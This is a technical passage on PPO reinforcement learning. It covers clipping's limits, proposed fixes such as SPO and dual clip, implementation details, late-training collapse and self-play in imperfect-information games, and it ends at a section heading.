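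According to the original PPO paper, clipping removes the *incentive* to move the ratio outside the range, but the ratio can still leave it. Many descriptions of PPO suggest something stronger, that clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, describes clipping as a safeguard that lets PPO take larger steps "while maintaining stability in the action probabilities".

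A single large step can take the ratio far outside the clipping range. Suppose a policy has two actions with one adjustable score for each, and the first action has a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +2. One gradient step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.80, a ratio of 8. Clipping has no effect on this step because the ratio was still 1 when the program computed the gradient. On the next step, the gradient for this action is zero, so it neither raises the probability further nor lowers it again. Real training uses much smaller steps, but it takes dozens or hundreds of them per batch.

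The ratio can also drift outwards after clipping has switched off a move's own gradient, because other moves still change the shared weights. Wang and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that moves a clipped ratio further out, any small enough step will do so. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the million samples they checked, depending on the task. Momentum, which makes an optimiser continue partly in the direction of earlier gradients, can add to the drift.

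The policy can change greatly even when the ratio stays within the clipping range, because the ratio covers only the action the agent took. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and the agent took the first. An update could leave that action at 0.10 while cutting the second to 0.0001 and raising the third to 0.8999. The recorded ratio would still be 1, but the KL divergence would be about 3.5, or 350 times the limit used in the original TRPO experiments. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this is an extreme case involving one data point. A large batch also includes other actions, and keeping the average ratio close to 1 does limit the average change in the policy. But this argument holds only if the ratios stay close to 1, which clipping cannot ensure.

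Measurements confirm that they often do not. Wang and colleagues trained PPO with ε = 0.2 on simulated robots and recorded the ratios at the end of each round of updates. The largest exceeded 4 on every task, and on three tasks more than 30% of all ratios lay outside the range. Xie and colleagues measured the average distance of the ratios from 1 in each batch and reported the highest value during training. With a policy network of three layers, it was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but over 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it exceeded 100 on all six. (They also cite Wang and colleagues for ratios as high as 40, but that number is a KL divergence from runs with ε = 0.6.)

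Clipping still restrains the policy in practice. When Wang and colleagues widened the clipping range to ε = 0.6 or removed clipping, the probability ratios grew much larger and training failed on every task. They take this as evidence against Ilyas and colleagues' view that PPO's performance comes from implementation tricks rather than clipping.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to pull a ratio back once it has left the range, which Wang and colleagues call *rollback*. Where the clipped objective is flat, theirs slopes in the opposite direction to the unclipped objective, and a parameter α sets how steeply. For an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, the slope with respect to the ratio is +2 without clipping, 0 with clipping, and −0.6 with rollback at α = 0.3.

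Their full method, Truly PPO, measures the policy change by KL divergence instead of the ratio. It subtracts a penalty of α times the divergence in a state only if that divergence exceeds a threshold and the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favours. On a simulated two-legged walker, Truly PPO needed 244,000 steps to reach a set score, compared with 454,000 for PPO, and later earned about 25% more reward. On a swimming task it earned 6% less. On the Atari game Breakout it finished with almost twice PPO's reward, whereas rollback on the ratio alone brought no significant gain on Atari. Wang and colleagues suspect that a strict limit on ratios can trap a policy that starts out badly, because it leaves little room for unlikely actions to become more likely.

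Xie and colleagues replace the flat section with a smooth curve:

$$L^{SPO}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\rho_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to the ratio ρ to zero shows that each term peaks at 1+ε for a positive advantage and at 1−ε for a negative one. The gradient therefore pushes the ratio towards that edge of the range from both sides. In the example with an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, the slope is −3, which pulls the ratio back much more strongly than rollback does.

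This method, SPO, kept the average distance of the ratios from 1 below 0.2 in every robotics experiment, but it didn't always earn more reward than PPO. With three-layer networks, PPO earned more on three of the six tasks, all ones where its ratios had stayed moderate, while SPO earned more on both tasks where PPO's ratios had become very large. With seven layers, SPO earned more on all six, and PPO earned less on every task than it had with three layers. Xie and colleagues changed only the depth of the network, so a PPO tuned for deep networks might have done better. Their results suggest that controlling the ratios more firmly helps when clipping fails to limit them, but can slow learning otherwise.

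The corrective gradient in the bottom right cell of the table can cause trouble of its own. For a bad action that has become more likely, the objective is ρ times a negative advantage, which has no lower limit. *Dual clip* addresses this. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for one-against-one matches in Honor of Kings, a multiplayer online battle arena game of the same genre as Dota 2. Their system generated games on a large number of processors and trained on data from many earlier policies, some of them very different from the current one. A ratio could therefore be huge before the first gradient step. For negative advantages, they changed the objective to

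$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\max\left(\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right),\; c\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

with a constant c greater than 1. Suppose the advantage is −2 and an action's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.50, a ratio of 50. The standard objective is −100, and this one move can dominate the minibatch. With c = 3, the objective stops at −6 and the gradient is zero.

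The drawback of dual clip is that the program ignores evidence against an action just when that action has become much more likely. This makes sense if the large ratio comes from stale data, as in Honor of Kings, since newer games will show whether the action is still bad. In small-scale PPO with fresh data, such ratios should be rarer, and discarding the correction is harder to justify. Ye and colleagues' agent beat top professional players, but it also had several other new components, so its victories don't show how much dual clip contributed. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later system that also used dual clip to avoid unstable training.

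*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-Tailed Gradients* reports that a few unusually large values strongly influenced PPO's gradients, and that this effect grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data.

*Outer-PPO* leaves the clipped objective alone and changes what happens after a batch. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, treat all the gradient steps on one batch as an estimate of a single direction, from the old weights θ_k to the final weights θ*. The new weights are then

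$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sigma(\theta^* - \theta_k)$$

Standard PPO corresponds to σ = 1, which takes the full proposed step. A smaller σ takes only part of the step, and a larger one goes beyond it. Widening the clipping range would also permit larger updates, but the optimiser would then compute the direction using policies further from the one that collected the data. Outer-PPO can estimate the direction within a moderate clipping range and then take a longer step.

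Tan and colleagues first tuned ordinary PPO with 600 trials for each of 14 tasks, then compared the methods using 64 new seeds per task. Changing σ improved results by 5% to 10% on Brax, a set of simulated robots, and on Jumanji, a varied collection of tasks, but not on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The best σ ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 and had to be tuned separately for each task, since a single value for a whole collection gave no significant benefit.

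The evidence for tighter limits is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that performance generally improved as the limits on updates tightened, but on some of Tan and colleagues' tasks the best policy came from continuing past the point where PPO would have stopped. The right size for an update seems to depend on the task and on how reliable the update's direction is, which neither ε nor a KL threshold measures.

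### Failures in small test problems

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt constructed simple problems in which standard PPO fails. Each problem requires only one decision, so the failures cannot come from delayed rewards.

In the first problem, the action is a number. The reward peaks near −0.9 and is pure noise outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. The policy is Gaussian, so it draws actions from a bell curve with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. PPO quickly moved the curve to the peak and narrowed it, but after about ten iterations the policy drifted away and the reward dropped.

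The cause is a combination of the Gaussian policy and clipping's inability to limit a single step. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

For an action two standard deviations from the mean, this equals 4 when σ is 0.5 and 200 when σ is 0.01. As the policy becomes more certain, one unusual sample can therefore move it far from the peak. It then samples a narrow range of actions in a region of pure noise and is very unlikely to find the peak again. A KL penalty reduced the problem because a large jump creates a strong gradient back towards the old policy before the next round of play. Replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and weights the samples more evenly, also worked.

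Another problem had a lower reward peak at +1 and a higher one at −2. The policy started as a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so it was about 4.5 times as likely to sample actions near +1 as near −2. PPO settled on the lower peak. A Beta policy that started almost uniform found the higher peak with the same clipped objective, so clipping was not the main cause of the failure.

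The remaining problem is the most relevant to games because its actions are discrete. Of the 100 actions, about half earn nothing, about half earn around 0.5, and one earns 1 on average. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in around half of the runs. If a batch does not include the best action, the mediocre ones look good by comparison, and PPO raises their probabilities until clipping sets the gradient to zero. The best action is then less likely to appear in the next batch, and the process repeats. In the terms used earlier, PPO maximises a correct reward but stops at a local optimum because it has not found anything better.

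Reducing the learning rate to one hundredth of the original helped, but 15% of the runs still failed. PPO with a reverse KL penalty, based on the divergence from the new policy to the old, succeeded in all 20 runs. This is probably because the KL divergence includes every action, so the penalty also responds when the probability of an action missing from the batch changes, whereas clipping uses only the recorded actions. But the penalty cannot show whether an untried action is good. With 1,000 actions, PPO with this penalty found the best action in only about 30% of runs, compared with less than 10% with clipping.

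Hsu and colleagues emphasise that KL-penalised PPO has a convergence guarantee in this setting and that clipping does not preserve it. Tan and colleagues point to a different theory, mirror learning, under which the clipped objective does guarantee steady improvement. The two positions are compatible because the mirror-learning guarantee assumes exact advantages for all actions, while a real batch may contain no example of the best action.

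The advantage of clipping in the 2017 ablation may have depended partly on the Gaussian policies used in those experiments. Hsu and colleagues found that a KL penalty performed about as well as clipping on the standard robotics tasks once they used Beta policies. The Atari benchmark could hardly have exposed the failure with 100 actions, because its games have between 3 and 18.

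## Implementation choices and training collapse

The clipped objective and the training loop leave many details to the programmer, and scores depend heavily on them. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that three versions of OpenAI's own PPO code scored about 275, 114 and 409 points on the Atari game Breakout. It lists 37 details that a programmer has to match to reproduce the last version. The original PPO paper mentions many of them only briefly or not at all.

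### What working code adds

Two studies measured the effect of such additions on simulated robots. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, tested four of them in all 16 combinations on two tasks, with five seeds each and a separately tuned learning rate. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five tasks and varied over 50 choices. Agents trained with every choice set at random learned little or nothing, so they varied one group of related choices at a time around a good baseline. They compared settings by their 95th-percentile scores, roughly what a programmer could expect after tuning the rest of the group with 20 random trials.

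| Addition | What the code does | Effect on simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage normalisation | Subtracts the minibatch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation | Little (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards | Necessary for the best scores (Engstrom and colleagues) |
| Reward clipping | Cuts scaled rewards to a range such as −10 to 10; on Atari, keeps only the sign | No clear evidence of a benefit after scaling (ICLR Blog Track) |
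| Observation normalisation | Shifts and rescales each input to mean 0 and variance 1 | Crucial on four of five tasks (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
| Critic clipping | Limits how far the critic's estimates move per batch | Harmful at every threshold tested (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
| Gradient clipping | Shrinks the combined gradient of both networks if its length exceeds 0.5 | Small gain (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
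| Initialisation | Starts the policy's last layer with very small weights | Raised scores on a humanoid by 66% (Andrychowicz and colleagues) |
| Learning-rate decay | Lowers the step size steadily to zero | Necessary for the best scores (Engstrom and colleagues) |

In a game with discrete actions, the small initial weights make every action about equally likely in every state, so early play doesn't depend on their random values. Atari code simply divides pixel values by 255 instead of normalising observations. The ICLR Blog Track article describes informal tests in which leaving out this division made the first update change the policy enormously.

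Critic clipping copies the idea behind the policy's objective. The code minimises

$$L^V = \max\left[\left(V_\theta - V^{targ}\right)^2,\; \left(\text{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{old}-\epsilon,\, V_{old}+\epsilon) - V^{targ}\right)^2\right]$$

When the value loss is clipped with ε = 0.2, the gradient for a state vanishes once the critic's estimate has moved 0.2 towards a more distant target. Unlike the limit on the probability ratio, this limit depends on the scale of the game's returns. If returns run into the hundreds and the program doesn't scale the rewards, the critic could need hundreds of batches to reach its targets.

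Games with many illegal moves also need *action masking*, which sets the score of each illegal action to minus infinity so that its probability and gradient are zero. The ICLR Blog Track article cites experiments in which masking was critical for beating all the earlier bots tested in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game.

### How much clipping contributes

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether PPO's scores come from the clipped objective or from the additions. They applied the additions to TRPO, removed them from PPO, and separately removed clipping from PPO. Each score is an average over at least 80 agents.

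| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without additions | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions raised PPO's scores by 17% to 20% and TRPO's by 9% to 76%. When both algorithms had the additions, PPO beat TRPO by 8% on the walker and 2% on the hopper, but lost by 22% on the humanoid. Much of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from comparing PPO with the additions to TRPO without them.

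The last row is harder to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance, though PPO scored 15% higher with clipping on the walker. They searched for the best combination of additions for the unclipped version, while standard PPO used a fixed set. The search selected a learning rate for the unclipped version that was five to seven and a half times lower than PPO's. Small steps can keep a policy close to the old one without clipping, which probably explains why training failed when Wang and colleagues removed clipping but not when Engstrom and colleagues did.

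Andrychowicz and colleagues found more support for the clipped objective, which beat the alternatives on four of five tasks. The plain policy gradient, which has no clipping, did badly on all five. But the best settings vary between tasks. For example, rescaling the critic's targets was crucial on the humanoid and harmful on the walker. The tuning behind Tan and colleagues' PPO baseline covered 11 settings and required training 2,400 agents per task. A method reported to beat PPO may therefore have been compared with a badly tuned version.

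### Additions that change the problem

Gradient clipping and learning-rate decay affect how PPO searches for a good policy. Other additions change which policy is best.

On Atari, standard code replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. This reward clipping lets one learning rate work for games with very different scores, but it removes the difference between small and large rewards. Suppose Cave has a mushroom worth 0.1 at the bottom of a shaft, 20 moves from the start, and the explorer cannot climb out again. After discounting, the mushroom is worth 0.08 at the start and the exit 0.55, so the explorer should head for the exit. Clipping raises the mushroom's value to 0.82 and leaves the exit at 0.55, so the best policy is now to jump into the shaft. Researchers normally report the unclipped game score, so a policy's training reward can rise while its published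 score falls.

Reward scaling is gentler because it preserves the relative sizes of rewards at any one time. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running sum, R_t = γR_{t−1} + r_t. Sullivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that most reinforcement-learning methods rely heavily on dense, well-normalised rewards. In Cave, where the reward is sparse, an explorer might first reach the exit after 10,000 moves. The standard deviation would then be about 0.01, so scaling would turn the reward of 1 into 100, which the usual clipping would cut to 10. As exits become more common, the standard deviation rises and the scaled reward for each exit falls, so the critic has to keep adjusting to a changing scale.

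Atari code often ends an episode when the player loses a life. Suppose the critic expects 5 more points from the current life and 10 from the remaining ones. Losing the life lowers the expected score by 5 points, but treating it as the end of the game lowers it by 15. This can make the agent too cautious. OpenAI's code also treats time-outs as real endings, with the consequences that Pardo and colleagues demonstrated.

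Advantage normalisation causes a different problem when a batch contains no reward. Suppose a minibatch has five moves, none of them rewarded, and small errors in the critic give these advantages:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated advantage | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| After normalisation | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | −1.41 | 1.41 |

The mean is 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.0014. Advantages a hundred times larger would give the same normalised values, so PPO responds to this noise as strongly as it would to a real difference between winning and losing moves. The second move's advantage is positive before normalisation but negative afterwards, so PPO makes that move less likely. A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily help, because shrinking all five errors by the same factor leaves the normalised values unchanged.

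Normalisation also weakens the entropy bonus relative to the noise. The usual coefficient of 0.01 is larger than any raw advantage, but less than a hundredth of the largest normalised one. Some of the noise cancels over many batches, but the policy can still drift towards arbitrary behaviour before it finds any reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues' finding that normalisation matters little is weak evidence about this case, because their robots earned reward for movement on almost every step.

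### Collapse late in training

PPO can also improve for millions of moves and then lose almost everything it has learned. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) studied this in *No Representation, No Trust*, using six Atari games and four simulated robots, with five seeds per setting. They traced the collapse to the policy's *representation*, the output of the network's last hidden layer. The policy computes its action probabilities from this output alone, so two positions with the same representation always get the same probabilities.

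To measure how much information the representation carries, they recorded it for a batch of observations, with one row per observation and one column per neuron. The *feature rank* is the number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation:

$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}$$

Here D is the number of neurons, 512 in the Atari networks, and the σ_j are the singular values of this table of numbers, ordered from largest to smallest. A rank of 1 means the layer passes on little more than one number about each position.

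The rank declined in five of the six Atari games. Moalla and colleagues ran each of the four robots with two types of neuron, and the rank declined in seven of these eight cases. The inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons grew steadily larger on every task. Performance collapsed in three Atari games and on three robots. The Atari collapses happened around single-digit ranks, when most neurons in the layer had died, meaning they output zero for every observation in the batch. The policy then chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every position. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high at that point, so a failing critic had not caused the collapse.

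One likely cause is that the training data keep changing. As the policy improves, it reaches new positions, and the returns the critic must predict change too. Using more epochs per batch, which fits the network more closely to temporary data, made the decline faster. Collapse also occurred with the usual four epochs when training ran long enough. However, Moalla and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, while standard PPO code lowers it to zero, so their results don't show how often collapse occurs under the usual schedule.

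#### Why clipping does not prevent it

Even in a healthy network, gradients from other positions can push a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range. This effect is often weak because different positions activate different combinations of neurons, but it grows stronger as the rank falls.

Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has only one working neuron. Suppose the neuron's output is 1 in position *x* and 3 in position *y*. In both positions, two actions start with equal probability and the first has a positive advantage. An update that raises the first action's probability in *x* from 0.50 to 0.60, the upper limit of the clipping range, also raises it in *y* from 0.50 to 0.77, so the ratio of new to old probability in *y* is 1.54. The gradient from *y* stops when that ratio passes 1.2, but the gradient from *x* keeps raising both probabilities.

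The Atari measurements fit this explanation. Near collapse, ratios that had left the clipping range fell far below its lower limit. Earlier, when the representation was still rich, ratios and rank had no clear link. The two problems probably reinforce each other, since large uncontrolled updates damage the representation further. But the evidence for this feedback applies mainly to the period around collapse, not to the slow decline before it.

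The policy doesn't recover because the network has also become worse at learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Moalla and colleagues tested this by training copies of the network from different stages, each for a fixed time, to imitate a randomly initialised network. The error was higher for later copies and rose sharply around collapse. Dead neurons contribute to the loss of plasticity because they pass back no gradient.

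#### Remedies

Moalla and colleagues' own remedy, *Proximal Feature Optimization* (PFO), adds a penalty for changing the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons, written φ, during an update:

$$L^{PFO}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\left\lVert \phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{old}(s_t)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

PFO applies its penalty before the activation function, so it works even on neurons that output zero. It raised the rank, reduced the number of dead neurons and kept the ratios closer to the clipping range. On Phoenix and another Atari game, Name This Game, it prevented collapse in all 15 runs per game, across three different numbers of epochs. The strength of the penalty was tuned only by choosing a suitable power of ten.

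Having the policy and the critic share all layers except their outputs also helped in these two games, where rewards are frequent. In Gravitar, which has sparse rewards, it made the rank and the score collapse. With few rewards to predict, the critic's representation deteriorates, and sharing layers spreads the damage to the policy. To check this, Moalla and colleagues hid each reward in Phoenix with 90% probability, and sharing layers became harmful there too. The choice matters for games because standard Atari code shares these layers.

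Moalla and colleagues also tested two changes to Adam, the optimiser that PPO code normally uses. Adam sets its steps using running averages of past gradients, which may be out of date once the policy has changed. Dohare and colleagues, who had earlier shown that PPO agents lose plasticity in long runs, recommended making Adam forget old gradient sizes faster. Moalla and colleagues tried this and also tried resetting the averages after each batch. Both changes improved the representation on Atari but did not reliably prevent collapse, and both did poorly on Gravitar. The experiments used fairly small networks without memory or normalisation layers, so the best remedy for larger game agents could be different.

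### What the training logs reveal

PPO programs usually log several quantities that can help to diagnose these failures.

If entropy falls rapidly before the score improves, the policy has probably converged too early. But high entropy doesn't prove that the agent is exploring usefully, since collapsed Atari policies also have high entropy. Comparing action probabilities across positions distinguishes useful exploration from collapse, because a collapsed policy gives the same probabilities in every position. Feature rank and the number of dead neurons can give earlier warning of collapse.

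The **KL divergence** between the old and new policies is commonly estimated by averaging either −log ρ or (ρ − 1) − log ρ over the recorded moves. The second estimate is less noisy. If every recorded action became 20% more likely, the first formula would give −0.18, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative, and the second would give 0.018. The ICLR Blog Track article gives 0.02 as a rough upper limit in normal training, and a much higher value often indicates a bug. Individual moves can still change a lot when the average is low. In Engstrom and colleagues' humanoid runs, the average stayed moderate while the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the clipping range.

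**Clip fraction** is the share of moves where clipping took effect. A high value suggests that the learning rate or the number of epochs is too large. A ratio of 1.21 counts the same as a ratio of 40, so the clip fraction doesn't measure how far the ratios moved from 1. After a collapse, both the clip fraction and the KL divergence can look reassuringly low because the policy has almost stopped changing. Before the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio should be exactly 1. If not, the program is calculating the old or new probabilities incorrectly.

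**Explained variance** measures how well the critic predicts its training targets:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(V^{targ} - V)}{\text{Var}(V^{targ})}$$

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts its targets perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the same number everywhere. If the agent has found no reward, the targets barely vary, so the value can be strongly negative even when the critic's errors are tiny. Ilyas and colleagues found that a high value doesn't show that the critic is accurate. It also doesn't show that the agent is playing well, because an explorer that keeps circling a patch of regrowing mushrooms has returns that are easy to predict.

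## Self-play: opponents, cycles and exploitable policies

An agent learning a two-player game needs an opponent to train against. Humans are too slow to play the millions of games that PPO needs, and the agent learns little more from a scripted opponent once it can beat it. Most game-playing agents therefore train by *self-play*, against current or earlier copies of themselves.

### The self-play loop

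In the simplest version, one network plays both sides. If the two roles differ, the observation also tells the network which player it is, as in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). The PPO loop hardly changes:

1. Freeze the policy and let it play both sides of N games.
2. Keep a separate record for each side. In a zero-sum game, one side's reward is minus the other's.
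3. Compute advantages within each record, treating the other side's moves as part of the surroundings.
4. Train the network on both records, then let the updated policy play both sides of the next batch.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that the game is an ordinary single-agent problem while the opponent's policy is frozen. Self-play changes the opponent, and therefore the problem, after every update. The critic's estimates go out of date because they were learned against the old opponent, and a policy that has learned to beat an earlier version of itself may do badly against the new one.

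The great advantage of self-play is that the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, there are no draws or discounting, and the agent wins with probability p. A well-trained critic then values the starting position at 2p − 1. A win exceeds this by 2(1 − p) and a loss falls short by 2p, so the average size of the surprise is

$$p\cdot 2(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 2p = 4p(1-p)$$

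Suppose a win is worth +1, a loss is worth −1, and the agent wins with probability p. At p = 0.5, every game's result differs from the critic's prediction by 1. At p = 0.01, 99 games in 100 are losses that differ from it by only 0.02, and the average difference over all games is 0.04. A beginner therefore learns very little from each game against an expert. In self-play, the opponent starts as a beginner and improves at the same pace as the agent, so wins and losses stay informative. This allowed Straka, Lisý and Schmid to train a superhuman agent on the win/loss reward alone (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

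An even match doesn't help if nobody ever wins. Two untrained players who always run out of time both get zero reward, like the explorer who never finds the exit of Cave. Even when one player wins, the result doesn't show which moves decided the game, so the critic still has to learn that.

A win rate that stays near 50% can't show whether the agent is improving. Rho and colleagues therefore tested their final policies against checkpoints saved throughout training. In simulated robot games such as sumo and boxing, the final policy won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint. This rules out one failure, in which a policy forgets how to beat earlier opponents as it learns to beat the latest one.

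### Cycles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how that failure arises. Suppose the policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against a copy of itself, rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The update makes paper more likely. Once both sides play mostly paper, scissors earns the most, and once they play mostly scissors, rock does.

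The table shows the results of an idealised update that uses the exact payoffs. The update multiplies each probability by *e* raised to that action's payoff, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The version with an entropy bonus also pulls each probability towards one third.

| Updates | No bonus: rock, paper, scissors | Best opponent earns | With bonus: rock, paper, scissors | Best opponent earns |
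|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.14, 0.62, 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.79, 0.03, 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.44, 0.30, 0.26 | 0.17 |

Without the bonus, the policy circles outwards and becomes easier to beat, even though every update improves its results against the opponent it has just faced. Adding the bonus doesn't stop the circling, but it makes the circles shrink.

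Cycles are typical of games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, known as *imperfect-information games*. Opponents in these games can exploit predictable play, so good play has to be partly random. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), policy-gradient methods in plain self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in such games.

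The entropy bonus works well here because playing each action a third of the time happens to be the best strategy. If winning with rock paid double, the best strategy would be 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, and a permanent bonus would keep the policy from reaching it. Programmers therefore often reduce the bonus during training.

### Exploitability

The "best opponent earns" columns give the policy's *exploitability*. For policies π₁ and π₂ in the two roles, and J the expected return of player 1, it is

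$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Exploitability is what the best possible opponent, called a *best response*, earns on average if it plays each role half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. An exploitability of zero means the policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player with such a policy at least breaks even on average against anyone, provided it plays both roles equally often.

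Calculating exploitability exactly requires finding the best response in every situation a player can face. In larger games, researchers instead train an opponent against the frozen policy and measure how much the opponent wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

### Remedies for cycling

A pool of past opponents stops the policy from specialising against its newest version. Rho and colleagues chose the latest checkpoint as the opponent with 60% to 80% probability and otherwise picked an older one at random. An older copy's moves come from a different policy, so on-policy training has to discard its half of the data from each game.

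*Fictitious play* computes a best response to the average of all earlier policies. This average converges to an equilibrium, but often slowly, and with neural networks each round requires a whole reinforcement-learning run.

*Double oracle* keeps a list of policies and solves the smaller game of choosing among them. It then adds a best response to that solution and repeats. This also converges, but again needs a full training run for every new policy.

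At every decision point, *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This total is the action's regret. Actions with more regret become more likely, and the average strategy converges to an equilibrium. CFR is the standard method when a computer can store every decision point in a table, but versions for neural networks have had noisy estimates or poor coverage of the situations that matter.

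*Magnetic mirror descent* (MMD) changes the update itself, so that the latest policy can converge without averaging. At each decision point, the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

where q(a) is the value of action *a*. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" ρ, and the third keeps it close to the previous policy. With a uniform magnet, the solution is

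$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \left(\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

The rock-paper-scissors table uses this formula with η = 1. α is 0 in the version without a bonus and 0.2 in the version with one.

### Testing PPO against specialised methods

PPO has counterparts to all three terms of MMD. It maximises return, its entropy bonus pulls the policy towards uniform play, and clipping restrains each update. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that poor tuning was the main reason PPO had done badly in imperfect-information games.

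To test this, they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex are played on nine-cell boards, and players cannot see each other's moves. In one version of each, a player who picks an occupied cell tries again, and in the other the player loses the turn. The five games each have between 6 million and 27 million *information states*, the distinct situations a player can be in given what it knows.

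Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms:

| Family | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play | NFSP |
| Double oracle | PSRO |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | ESCHER |
| Specialised regularised policy gradient | R-NaD |
| Generic policy gradient | PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD |

For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random configurations with three seeds each, training for 10 million steps. They then retrained the best five configurations with ten fresh seeds, so that any that had just been lucky in the first round would lose their advantage. The first round took 5,250 runs and the second took 1,750.

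None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic policy gradient methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close to or matched them in a few cases. PSRO found equilibria in some runs on one version of Dark Hex but was otherwise mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER was uncompetitive throughout. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

The entropy bonus had a large effect on performance. Across the three generic methods, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while the PPO defaults in seven popular libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. A programmer who tests PPO in self-play with one of these defaults could easily conclude that the algorithm doesn't work in such games.

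Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proved their hypothesis. They used only five games, four of them rather similar, and tested one representative of each rival family, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps, so longer training could change the order. They also centred the hyperparameter search for the generic methods on an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which earlier work on MMD had found effective, whereas the rivals mostly started from the defaults in published code. However, letting PSRO train each best response up to 20 times longer made its results worse.

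A method can also beat its rivals without reaching equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code, its final exploitability was about 0.14 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 on the lose-a-turn version of Dark Hex. A version of CFR that stores the whole game in a table reached about 0.001 or less on both. PPO and its relatives are therefore attractive mainly for games too large for such tables.

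### What still limits PPO in self-play

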